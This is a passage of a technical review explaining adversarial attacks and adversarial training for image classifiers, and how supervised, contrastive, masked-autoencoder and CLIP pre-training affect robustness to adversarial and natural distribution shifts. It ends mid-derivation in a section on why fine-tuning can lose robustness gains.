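# How pre-training and self-supervised initialisation affect adversarial robustness and training cost

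## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and pre-training

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, scores each class on a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest score. In a neural network, the scores depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights, which training changes in many small steps. Each step begins with a forward pass, in which the network computes scores for a batch of labelled images. A loss function turns the scores and the correct labels into one number, which is low when the scores favour the correct labels. A backward pass then computes the gradient of the loss, which is how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and the training algorithm moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

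A classifier's weights can start at random or at values produced by an earlier training run on other data or another task. That earlier run is called pre-training, and it is attractive when labelled images are scarce, as they often are in medical imaging. It is hard to say how the starting weights affect a classifier's reliability, partly because classifiers can fail in more than one way. They can fail on images that merely look different from their training images, such as sketches or blurred photographs, and on images that someone has deliberately altered to cause an error. Adversarial training, the standard defence against deliberate alteration, takes several times as much computation per step as ordinary training, so the starting weights may also affect how much computation is needed.

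### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model misclassifies it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state the condition formally. Take an image $x$ that the classifier correctly assigns to class $c$, and let $g_j(z)$ be its score for class $j$ on an input $z$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

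$$\arg\max_j g_j(z) \neq c, \qquad \|z-x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d .$$

This means that the classifier mislabels $z$, $z$ lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, and $z$ is a valid image, with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1.

The perturbation budget is $\varepsilon$, and the subscript $p$ specifies how distance is measured. Most work uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change every colour value in the image by up to four levels at once. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean distance, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Both allow a large change in a few places if the rest of the image stays nearly untouched.

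The conventional budget on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 images in ten classes, is 8/255. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, 4/255 is common. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) train with this budget in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. They also test against $\ell_2$ attacks with a budget of 2 and $\ell_1$ attacks with a budget of 75, because a model that resists one kind of perturbation may not resist another. Robustness figures are therefore hard to interpret without the norm and budget.

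*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses only a linear model to explain why changes as small as four levels out of 255 can matter. A linear model computes $w^\top x$, a weighted sum of the pixel values, so adding a perturbation $\eta$ changes the sum by $w^\top \eta$. The attacker's best choice under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ is $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which moves each pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the sum. If there are $n$ pixel values and the weights have average absolute value $m$, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at $\varepsilon = 4/255$ the sum grows by about $2{,}360m$, although no single value changes visibly. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less, because its effects on different pixel values mostly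 cancel.

### Finding adversarial examples

Deep networks are not linear, but over a small region a linear approximation may be good enough to attack them. That is the idea behind the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in the same paper:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the loss and $\nabla_x$ the gradient with respect to the image. The backward pass used in training can also compute this gradient if the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues down to the pixels. FGSM takes a single full-size step in the direction that raises the loss.

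Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack for training. With $x^t$ for the image after $t$ steps, the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

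The step size is $\alpha$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted perturbations. The projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ moves any image outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, this means clipping each value separately. The method is called "descent" even though the attack increases the loss, because this is equivalent to descending on the negative loss. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. PGD-K is PGD with K steps.

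Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks against an attack with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. A colour value of 120 can therefore end anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 115 and the gradient's sign is positive at every step, the value reaches 127 after six steps. The seventh would take it to 129, but the projection cuts it back to 128. Every other value in the image moves at the same time, and the gradient's signs can flip as the image changes. FGSM takes only one step, so it can't adjust to these flips.

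Plain PGD is good enough to train against but can mislead as a test. If an attack fails, the model may be robust, or the attack may have been bad. Croce and Hein trace PGD's failures partly to its fixed step size and partly to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With $p_j$ for the probability that the network assigns to class $j$, the gradient of cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x g_y + \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,\nabla_x g_j .$$

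When the network gives the correct class a probability $p_y$ close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term of the gradient is nearly zero and rounding can make the whole gradient exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant produces this condition without changing any of its decisions, so a model can look robust for purely numerical reasons.

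Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy loss, and the other targets specific wrong classes with a loss that is a ratio of score differences, which rescaling the scores doesn't change. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients; it tries random changes and keeps those that help. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses it and describes it as a popular benchmark.

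### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small even after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

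$\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of images and labels, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization by choosing a single set of weights for all images. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses this objective, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training approximates it with PGD. At each step, PGD attacks the current batch using the current weights, and the network then takes an ordinary training step on the attacked images. The worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do, but Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem to argue that these steps should still reduce the worst-case loss. The theorem states that, for a smooth loss, the gradient at the worst perturbation is also a gradient of the worst-case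 loss. They concede that its conditions do not strictly hold. Common network components have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem motivates the method but does not prove that it works.

Adversarial training needs new adversarial images at each step, because a perturbation that fooled the network a thousand steps ago may no longer fool it. If the network trained on stored examples, it would learn to resist only an attacker who had stopped adapting. Generating these new images is why adversarial training takes so much compute.

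The objective does not specify the initial value of $\theta$, so training can start from either random or pre-trained weights. The choice matters because the true minimum is hard to find. The problem is non-convex, the data are finite and training stops after a limited number of steps, so two runs with the same objective but different starting points can end with different weights.

### What a training step costs

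The cost of a step follows from counting passes through the network. An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass. A step of PGD-K adversarial training needs a gradient with respect to the image for each of the K attack steps, and each of those takes a forward and a backward pass of its own. These passes cannot run side by side, because each begins from the image that the previous one produced. After the attack comes one more forward-backward pass, to update the weights. The total is

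$$K \text{ (attack)} + 1 \text{ (weight update)} = K+1$$

forward-backward passes. PGD-10 training thus costs about 11 times as much per step as ordinary training, PGD-7 about 8 times, and training on FGSM examples twice as much. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, derive the rule this way, and so does *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020). Other papers leave out the weight update and give the factor as K. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of adversarial fine-tuning, puts the cost at ten times for K = 10.

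The rule counts passes, but passes can take different amounts of time. An attack pass needs no gradients for the weights, so efficient code can run it faster than a training pass. The rule also covers only a single step. Total compute depends on how many steps a run takes, and pre-training might reduce that number.

Using a smaller K reduces computation but carries a risk. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) used one-step attacks from a random starting point, and introduced the term catastrophic overfitting for the sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks that can occur when a model trains on one-step attacks. The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues avoids the extra passes in a different way. It computes the gradients for the weights and the image in the same backward pass, trains on each batch several times in a row so that the perturbation can build up, and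 reduces the number of passes over the dataset to match.

### TRADES

Training only on attacked images usually lowers accuracy on normal ones. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) use a toy problem to show that this conflict can come from the problem itself and not just from a defect of training. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into intervals of length $\varepsilon$, and the correct class alternates from one interval to the next. A classifier that knows the pattern makes no errors on unperturbed points. But every point lies within $\varepsilon$ of a neighbouring interval, so an attacker who can move points that far can fool it every time. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half the points, but no attacker can increase its error.

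Their analysis splits the error under attack into two parts: the points that the classifier already gets wrong, and the points that it gets right but that sit so close to a decision boundary that a permitted perturbation can push them across. The TRADES loss has a term for each. In the notation of *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, with $f_\theta(x)$ for the predicted class probabilities and $x'$ for the attacked image, it is

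$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big).$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions on unattacked images. The second penalises predictions that change under attack, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A larger $\beta$ makes predictions more stable under attack but less accurate on unattacked images. (Zhang and colleagues write $1/\lambda$ for $\beta$.) Because the second term does not involve the label, it can also use unlabelled images.

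Versions of TRADES differ in the attack. Zhang and colleagues search for the $x'$ that moves the prediction furthest from the prediction on $x$. They start the search from $x$ plus a little random noise, because at $x$ itself the two predictions are the same and the gradient is zero. The attack in the 2025 benchmark instead maximises the cross-entropy loss, whichever loss is used for training, to keep the comparison fair. Counting passes as before, TRADES needs slightly more than K+1 passes, because the weight update has to process both the clean and the attacked batch. The published algorithm allows either random or pre-trained initial weights.

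### Kinds of pre-training

A pre-trained classifier consists of a backbone $g$, which turns an image into a list of numbers (its representation), and a final layer $h$, which turns the representation into class scores, so that $f(x) = h(g(x))$. A new task usually has new classes, so practitioners keep the backbone and replace the final layer. Families of pre-training differ in the task used to train the backbone.

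Supervised pre-training is the oldest and simplest form. The network learns to classify images from a large labelled dataset, typically ImageNet-1k (1,000 classes, about 1.3 million training images) or the larger ImageNet-21k, also called ImageNet-22k (about 14 million images). Some backbones are trained on the larger set first and then the smaller.

Contrastive learning needs no labels. The training program makes two altered copies, or views, of each image by cropping, flipping and changing colours. The network should give the two views of one image similar representations and give different images different ones. In a common form the loss for a view with representation $z_i$ and partner $z_i^+$ is

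$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_i^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{j \ne i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)},$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over all the other views in the batch, the partner included, and the constant $\tau$ sets how heavily the closest competitors count. It is a classification loss in disguise, in which the correct "class" of a view is its partner.

A masked autoencoder (MAE) divides an image into patches, commonly 196 squares of 16×16 pixels, and hides most of them, often three quarters. An encoder processes the remaining 49 patches, a smaller decoder predicts the pixels of the hidden ones, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. Only the encoder is kept after pre-training. This pre-training uses no class labels or comparisons between images, and the encoder's representations may need more adjustment before a classifier can use them.

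Image-text pre-training uses images with their captions, usually from the web. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known example. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and for a batch of $N$ pairs it computes the similarity of all $N^2$ image-caption combinations. The loss falls as the $N$ true pairs become more similar and the other combinations less similar. Such a model can classify images without further training. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model chooses the caption closest to the image.

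### Fine-tuning, and where the attack comes in

Methods for adapting a pre-trained backbone to a new task differ in how many weights they train. Linear probing keeps the backbone frozen and trains only a new final layer. Full fine-tuning trains all the weights, starting the backbone from its pre-trained values and often using a lower learning rate for it than for the new layer.

Linear probing takes very little compute in ordinary training, since the program can compute each image's representation once and store it. Most of that saving disappears in adversarial training because the attacked images change at every step. Finding them takes forward and backward passes through the whole network, whether or not it is frozen, so linear probing saves compute only on the weight update.

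Adversarial attacks can be used in pre-training, fine-tuning, both or neither. Ordinary pre-training uses unattacked data, with or without labels, while adversarial pre-training attacks the inputs. Adversarial pre-training with labels is adversarial training on the pre-training dataset. Without labels, the attack increases another loss, such as a contrastive loss, or chooses which patches to mask in a masked autoencoder's input. The table lists the four combinations and the approximate compute per step in each stage, relative to an ordinary supervised step, with PGD-K as the attack.

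| | Fine-tuning on unattacked images | Fine-tuning on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary pre-training** | Standard transfer learning; the model never trains on an attack. Cost: 1, then 1. | Adversarial fine-tuning from an ordinary start, as in Singh and colleagues. Cost: 1, then K+1. |
| **Adversarial pre-training** | Any robustness has to survive fine-tuning without attacks. Cost: K+1, then 1. | The model trains on attacks in both stages. Cost: K+1, then K+1. |

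In papers, "clean" or "standard" pre-training generally means ordinary pre-training, while "robust" pre-training means adversarial pre-training. Pre-training does not always add new data. Singh and colleagues start from networks with ordinary pre-training on ImageNet-1k, then train them adversarially on the same images, so any gain from this start must come from the pre-trained weights.

### Clean, robust and out-of-distribution accuracy

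Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that a model classifies correctly in a test set resembling its training data. For example, a test photograph of a school bus counts towards clean accuracy if the model labels it "school bus".

An attacker may now change each colour value in the photograph by at most 4/255, so it looks the same to a person. The photograph counts towards robust accuracy only if the model still classifies it as "school bus" after the attack. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave the image unchanged. Measured robust accuracy is also an upper limit on the true value, since a better attack might have found a perturbation that this one missed. Any robust accuracy figure should therefore be reported with the name of the attack, because 50% under PGD-20 is a weaker claim than 50% under AutoAttack.

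Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on images that differ from the training data without any attacker's involvement, such as a pencil sketch of the bus or a heavily blurred copy of the original photograph. The sketch's pixels differ from the photograph's by much more than a budget of 4/255 allows, but nobody chose its lines to exploit this particular network. Many papers call both OOD accuracy and accuracy under attack "robustness", which makes their claims easy to misread. *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, for example, averages accuracy under "common" perturbations such as snow, blur and JPEG compression with accuracy under attack.

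OOD accuracy measures whether a model correctly labels inputs such as the sketch of the bus. OOD detection is a separate task, in which a detector has to recognise inputs that fit none of the available classes. For example, if a classifier of road vehicles receives a microscope image of blood cells, the right response is to give no label.

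## Accuracy on shifted data after ordinary pre-training

Ordinary pre-training usually raises accuracy on both clean and shifted data. Models with higher clean accuracy tend to score higher on shifted data regardless of how they were trained. A pre-trained network that recognises more sketches may therefore have learned something about differences in style, or it may simply be a better classifier overall. To distinguish these explanations, researchers compare each model with others of the same clean accuracy.

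### The test sets

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) distinguish synthetic shifts, which researchers make by altering existing test images, from natural shifts, which consist of unaltered images from another source. The usual test sets for ImageNet classifiers use some or all of ImageNet's classes, so researchers can test a classifier on them without retraining it.

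| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure |
| ObjectNet | Real objects against varied backgrounds, at varied rotations and viewpoints |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions such as paintings and sculptures, in 200 classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, misclassifies |
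| ImageNet-C | ImageNet test images with 15 computer-generated corruptions, such as noise and blur, at five severities |

Only ImageNet-C is synthetic. The "A" in ImageNet-A stands for "adversarial", but the dataset consists of unperturbed photographs selected for their difficulty, so accuracy on it is OOD accuracy, not robust accuracy.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a model $f$ as its OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that its in-distribution (ID) accuracy predicts:

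$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big).$$

The function $\beta$ is a line fitted to a scatter plot of baseline models, with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other. For ImageNet, the baseline models are networks trained on its standard training set with no special measures for robustness. Taori and colleagues fit the line after replacing each accuracy $p$ with its logit, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

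Suppose, with invented numbers and a straight line on the ordinary scale for simplicity, that the baseline models follow $\beta(x) = 1.2x - 30$, in percentage points. Model A, trained from random weights, has 75% ID accuracy and 60% OOD accuracy. The line gives 60% at that ID accuracy, so A's effective robustness is 0. Model B, pre-trained and then fine-tuned, reaches 85% and 72%. It classifies far more shifted images correctly than A, but the line gives 72% at its ID accuracy, so its effective robustness is also 0. Model C has 75% and 70%, so its effective robustness is 10 points.

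Someone choosing a classifier might still prefer B, which has the highest accuracy on both test sets. Effective robustness shows only whether a training method changes the relation between the two accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore pair it with relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy an intervention produces. B's relative robustness over A is 12 points.

### How well the line predicts

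Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions and fitted the line to the 78 standard models. The fit had a rounded $r^2$ of 1.00 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet. Most proposed robustness interventions left models on or near the line. Robustness to synthetic shifts also poorly predicted robustness to natural ones. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 correlated at 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and at −0.05 with effective robustness to PGD attacks.

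Accuracy on ImageNet-A follows a different pattern because the dataset was filtered against one particular network. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, and above that level each extra point of ImageNet accuracy brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A small gain in ImageNet accuracy can therefore produce a large gain on ImageNet-A.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the work to over 3,000 models and to tasks outside ImageNet, including satellite images and wildlife camera photographs. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern deep networks. For CIFAR-10 models tested on CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected version of the dataset, the line had an $R^2$ of 0.997 across 1,060 models. Changing the architecture, training time or number of training images moved a model along the line and rarely off it.

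They offer a simple model of why this might happen. Let the class be $y = \pm 1$, and let an image be a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers with mean $y\mu$ and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy $\Phi\big(\theta^\top\mu / (\sigma\|\theta\|)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the data shift, so that the mean becomes $a\mu + b\Delta$, for a random direction $\Delta$, and the noise becomes $s\sigma$. The new accuracy is

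$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{a\,\theta^\top\mu + b\,\theta^\top\Delta}{s\,\sigma\,\|\theta\|}\right).$$

In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$, so the term with $\Delta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$. What remains is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx \frac{a}{s}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}),$$

a line with the same slope for every classifier. The argument needs $\Delta$ to be independent of $\theta$. An attacker who knows the model chooses $\Delta$ to hurt it, and the line breaks down, which is one reason why OOD accuracy says little about robust accuracy. Pre-training can break the independence in the model's favour. If the pre-training data contain information about $\Delta$, the starting weights can carry it, and the model can end up above the line.

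Some shifts produce no clean line. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Adding ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 gave an $R^2$ of only 0.44, although noise with the same covariance as the images raised it to 0.93. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can even make the slope negative, so that models with higher ID accuracy do worse on shifted data. Effective robustness therefore means little unless the baseline models form a line.

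### Which pre-trained models leave the line

Fine-tuned models often stay on the same line. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pre-trained on ImageNet, which scored higher on both ID and OOD data than networks trained from random weights. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, the fine-tuned networks still fell on the same line as the others, like model B in the example. On the wildlife photographs, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet includes objects seen from more viewpoints than the wildlife cameras capture, which helps when the test photographs come from new cameras. Satellite images are all taken from directly above, so the extra viewpoints would help less there.

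More data doesn't guarantee a gain either. In the tests by Taori and colleagues, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes stood 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram images stood 1.5 points above it. Another, trained on 300 million images from Google's JFT collection, fell 0.23 points below. They also trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one image in 32, and on subsets of its classes, which changed accuracy but not effective robustness. The content of the extra data therefore probably matters, and image-text models soon allowed a much stronger test of that idea.

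### CLIP's gain, and where it comes from

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP and tested it on seven natural shifts zero-shot, meaning without training on ImageNet's labels. An ordinary ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on the shifted sets as on ImageNet's own test images. Zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift, far more than any earlier result in this line of work.

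CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in too many ways for that experiment to identify the cause. It had 400 million training images from a different source, captions in place of labels, written prompts at test time and a contrastive loss. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tried to separate the effects of these differences. The subsampling experiments had already provided evidence against dataset size alone as the explanation.

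To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one network on the images and this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both networks followed nearly the same line, and neither came near OpenAI's CLIP. Loading the text encoder from OpenAI's trained CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness. The best caption-trained model in their comparison of caption formats reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so a modest benefit from language would be hard to see.

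Their other main experiment is more persuasive because it uses data on which CLIP does gain effective robustness: YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. Fang and colleagues took a network trained on the images alone with the contrastive method SimCLR and fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier. They got the labels by searching the captions for ImageNet class names and keeping the 11% of images with exactly one match. This model reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, against 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all the images and captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's, even though its training involved no language model.

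The contrastive loss was no better an explanation. The self-supervised methods SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV had little or no effective robustness after pre-training on ImageNet. Over a hundred variations in the test-time prompts changed effective robustness only as much as mixing in random guesses would. Fang and colleagues conclude that the more diverse training images explain almost all of the gain, and that captions help indirectly, by making it possible to train on varied, unlabelled images. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) reopened the question of whether captions also help directly. The data explanation still has better-controlled evidence, though "diverse" does not specify what the data must contain.

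### Had CLIP already seen the test?

A web image collection this large may include the test images themselves. Radford and colleagues looked for duplicates in 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the largest estimated effect was 0.6. But training images can make a test easier even if they don't duplicate any test images.

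In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed both copies and close matches of test images from CLIP's training data. They used a deduplicated set of about 200 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar than that. For ImageNet-Sketch, they deleted 8.3 million images. After CLIP was retrained from scratch on the rest, its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A standard ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score roughly 14%, so CLIP kept most of its advantage.

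However, the deletions left many sketches behind. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, sketches of other animals could stay. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimate that renditions, which include sketches, paintings and graphics, made up at least 6.4% of the pruned collection, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. They trained a classifier to separate renditions from natural images and used it to clean the test sets and to collect 57 million natural images from LAION. They then retrained CLIP on those images.

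| CLIP's training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural test images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, CLIP loses more than half of its accuracy on them. The relative loss stayed about the same from 4 million training images to 57 million, which gives some reason to expect a similar loss at the scale of the original CLIP, though nobody has run that experiment here. The 2024 result is consistent with the 2023 measurements but changes their interpretation by showing that CLIP needed sketches in training, though not a sketch of the same dog.

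Radford and colleagues had found a small example of the same limit. Zero-shot CLIP scored 88% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, which is worse than logistic regression on the raw pixels. CLIP's training data contained almost no images like those digits.

On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, CLIP trained only on natural images kept the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on the full mixture, so renditions do not explain all of CLIP's robustness. Varied web photographs evidently help with other photographs. It is harder to test whether they help by covering the same unusual angles and backgrounds, because nobody has a clear rule for deciding which photographs are like ObjectNet's.

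Results from text models give some support to the idea that diverse pre-training data improves robustness. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, built a benchmark from seven language datasets with realistic shifts. Pre-trained transformers such as BERT lost substantially less accuracy under shift than older models did. Larger models were not necessarily more robust, but more diverse pre-training data could help. The benefit depends on the kind of shift. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models on noisy data and found the pre-trained transformers less robust than the traditional models.

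### Supervised, contrastive and masked pre-training on the same images

If the data matter most, methods that learn from the same images should reach similar OOD accuracy. Results from He, Chen and colleagues (2021) can be used to check this. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* compares MAE models fine-tuned on ImageNet with supervised models, all of them vision transformers (ViTs) in the sizes Base, Large and Huge. The ImageNet-C column gives mean corruption error, where lower is better and AlexNet, an early deep network, scores 100. The other columns give accuracy in per cent.

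| Model | ImageNet-C (error) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Base | 45.8 | 27.2 | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| MAE, Base | 51.7 | 35.9 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| Supervised, Large | 42.3 | 29.6 | 50.9 | 37.5 |
| MAE, Large | 41.8 | 57.1 | 59.9 | 45.3 |
| Supervised, Huge | 41.3 | 33.1 | 50.3 | 38.0 |
| MAE, Huge | 33.8 | 68.2 | 64.4 | 49.6 |

At Base size, MAE is less accurate than supervised training on every test set except ImageNet-A. At Huge size, it is far more accurate on all four. The supervised models gain little from extra size, while the MAE models keep improving. So the pre-training task can matter a lot for raw OOD accuracy, at least in large networks. The table doesn't adjust for accuracy on ImageNet itself, so it doesn't show how much of the gain is effective robustness.

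*MultiMAE* (2022) adds two methods that train on pairs of views, MoCo-v3 and DINO, to the comparison, and all the models are Base size. MoCo-v3 is contrastive. DINO trains a network to match the output that a slowly changing copy of itself gives for another view of the same image, without pushing different images apart.

| Base-size model | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (error) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
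|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8 | 49.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 | 31.4 |
| MoCo-v3 | 82.8 | 46.2 | 33.2 | 48.4 | 35.6 |
| DINO | 83.1 | 45.5 | 35.5 | 48.1 | 35.4 |
| MAE | 83.3 | 51.6 | 35.1 | 49.3 | 35.5 |

The self-supervised methods score nearly the same on renditions and sketches. They differ on corruptions, where MAE does worst of all, perhaps because the other two learn to ignore changes between altered views while MAE learns to reconstruct pixels. MAE beats supervised training by 10.9 points on ImageNet-A, which is no more than its ImageNet accuracy would predict. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rises 8 points for each point gained on ImageNet, so MAE's 1.5-point lead on ImageNet would predict a lead of about 12.

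The supervised model here also scores 5.9 points lower on ImageNet-R than the one in the MAE paper. That gap is enough to change whether MAE beats supervised training on renditions at this size, so any ranking of methods depends partly on how carefully the baseline was trained. *SupMAE* (2022) combines the two approaches by adding a supervised objective to MAE, and reports an average score over the same four test sets 1.8 points above MAE and 4.2 above a supervised transformer.

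In *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?*, Zhong and colleagues (2022) found that contrastive models usually lost less accuracy than supervised ones when the downstream data was corrupted, but lost more when the pre-training images had corrupted pixels or scrambled patches. Contrastive methods learn only from the images, so damaged pre-training images may reduce their accuracy more than that of supervised methods, which also learn from labels.

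Newer tests use much the same models. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of shifts with continuously adjustable strength, compares Base-size transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-1k using MAE, MoCo-v3 and the first version of DINO. Its supervised comparison model learned from the larger ImageNet-21k, so the comparison changes both the pre-training data and the task. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) varied the attention structure of vision transformers, roughly which patches of an image draw on information from which others, and compared models of matched skill. Effective robustness did not track attention structure, which suggests that this structure is not the cause of any robustness pre-trained transformers carry over to shifted data.

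### Why fine-tuning can lose the gain

A pre-trained model can lose effective robustness when it adapts to a particular dataset. Radford and colleagues kept CLIP's backbone frozen and fitted a new final layer to ImageNet's training set. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet, but rose on ImageNet-V2, the set most like ImageNet. When the new layer was fitted to fewer labelled examples per class, CLIP kept more of its effective robustness but gained less accuracy on ImageNet. Effective robustness also falls almost steadily during full fine-tuning, according to a 2021 finding by Andreassen and colleagues that Fang and colleagues cite.

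Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain part of this with a linear model. Let the backbone be a matrix $B$ and the final layer a vector $v$, so the prediction for an input $x$ is $v^\top B x$. With squared error on training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, the gradient for the backbone is

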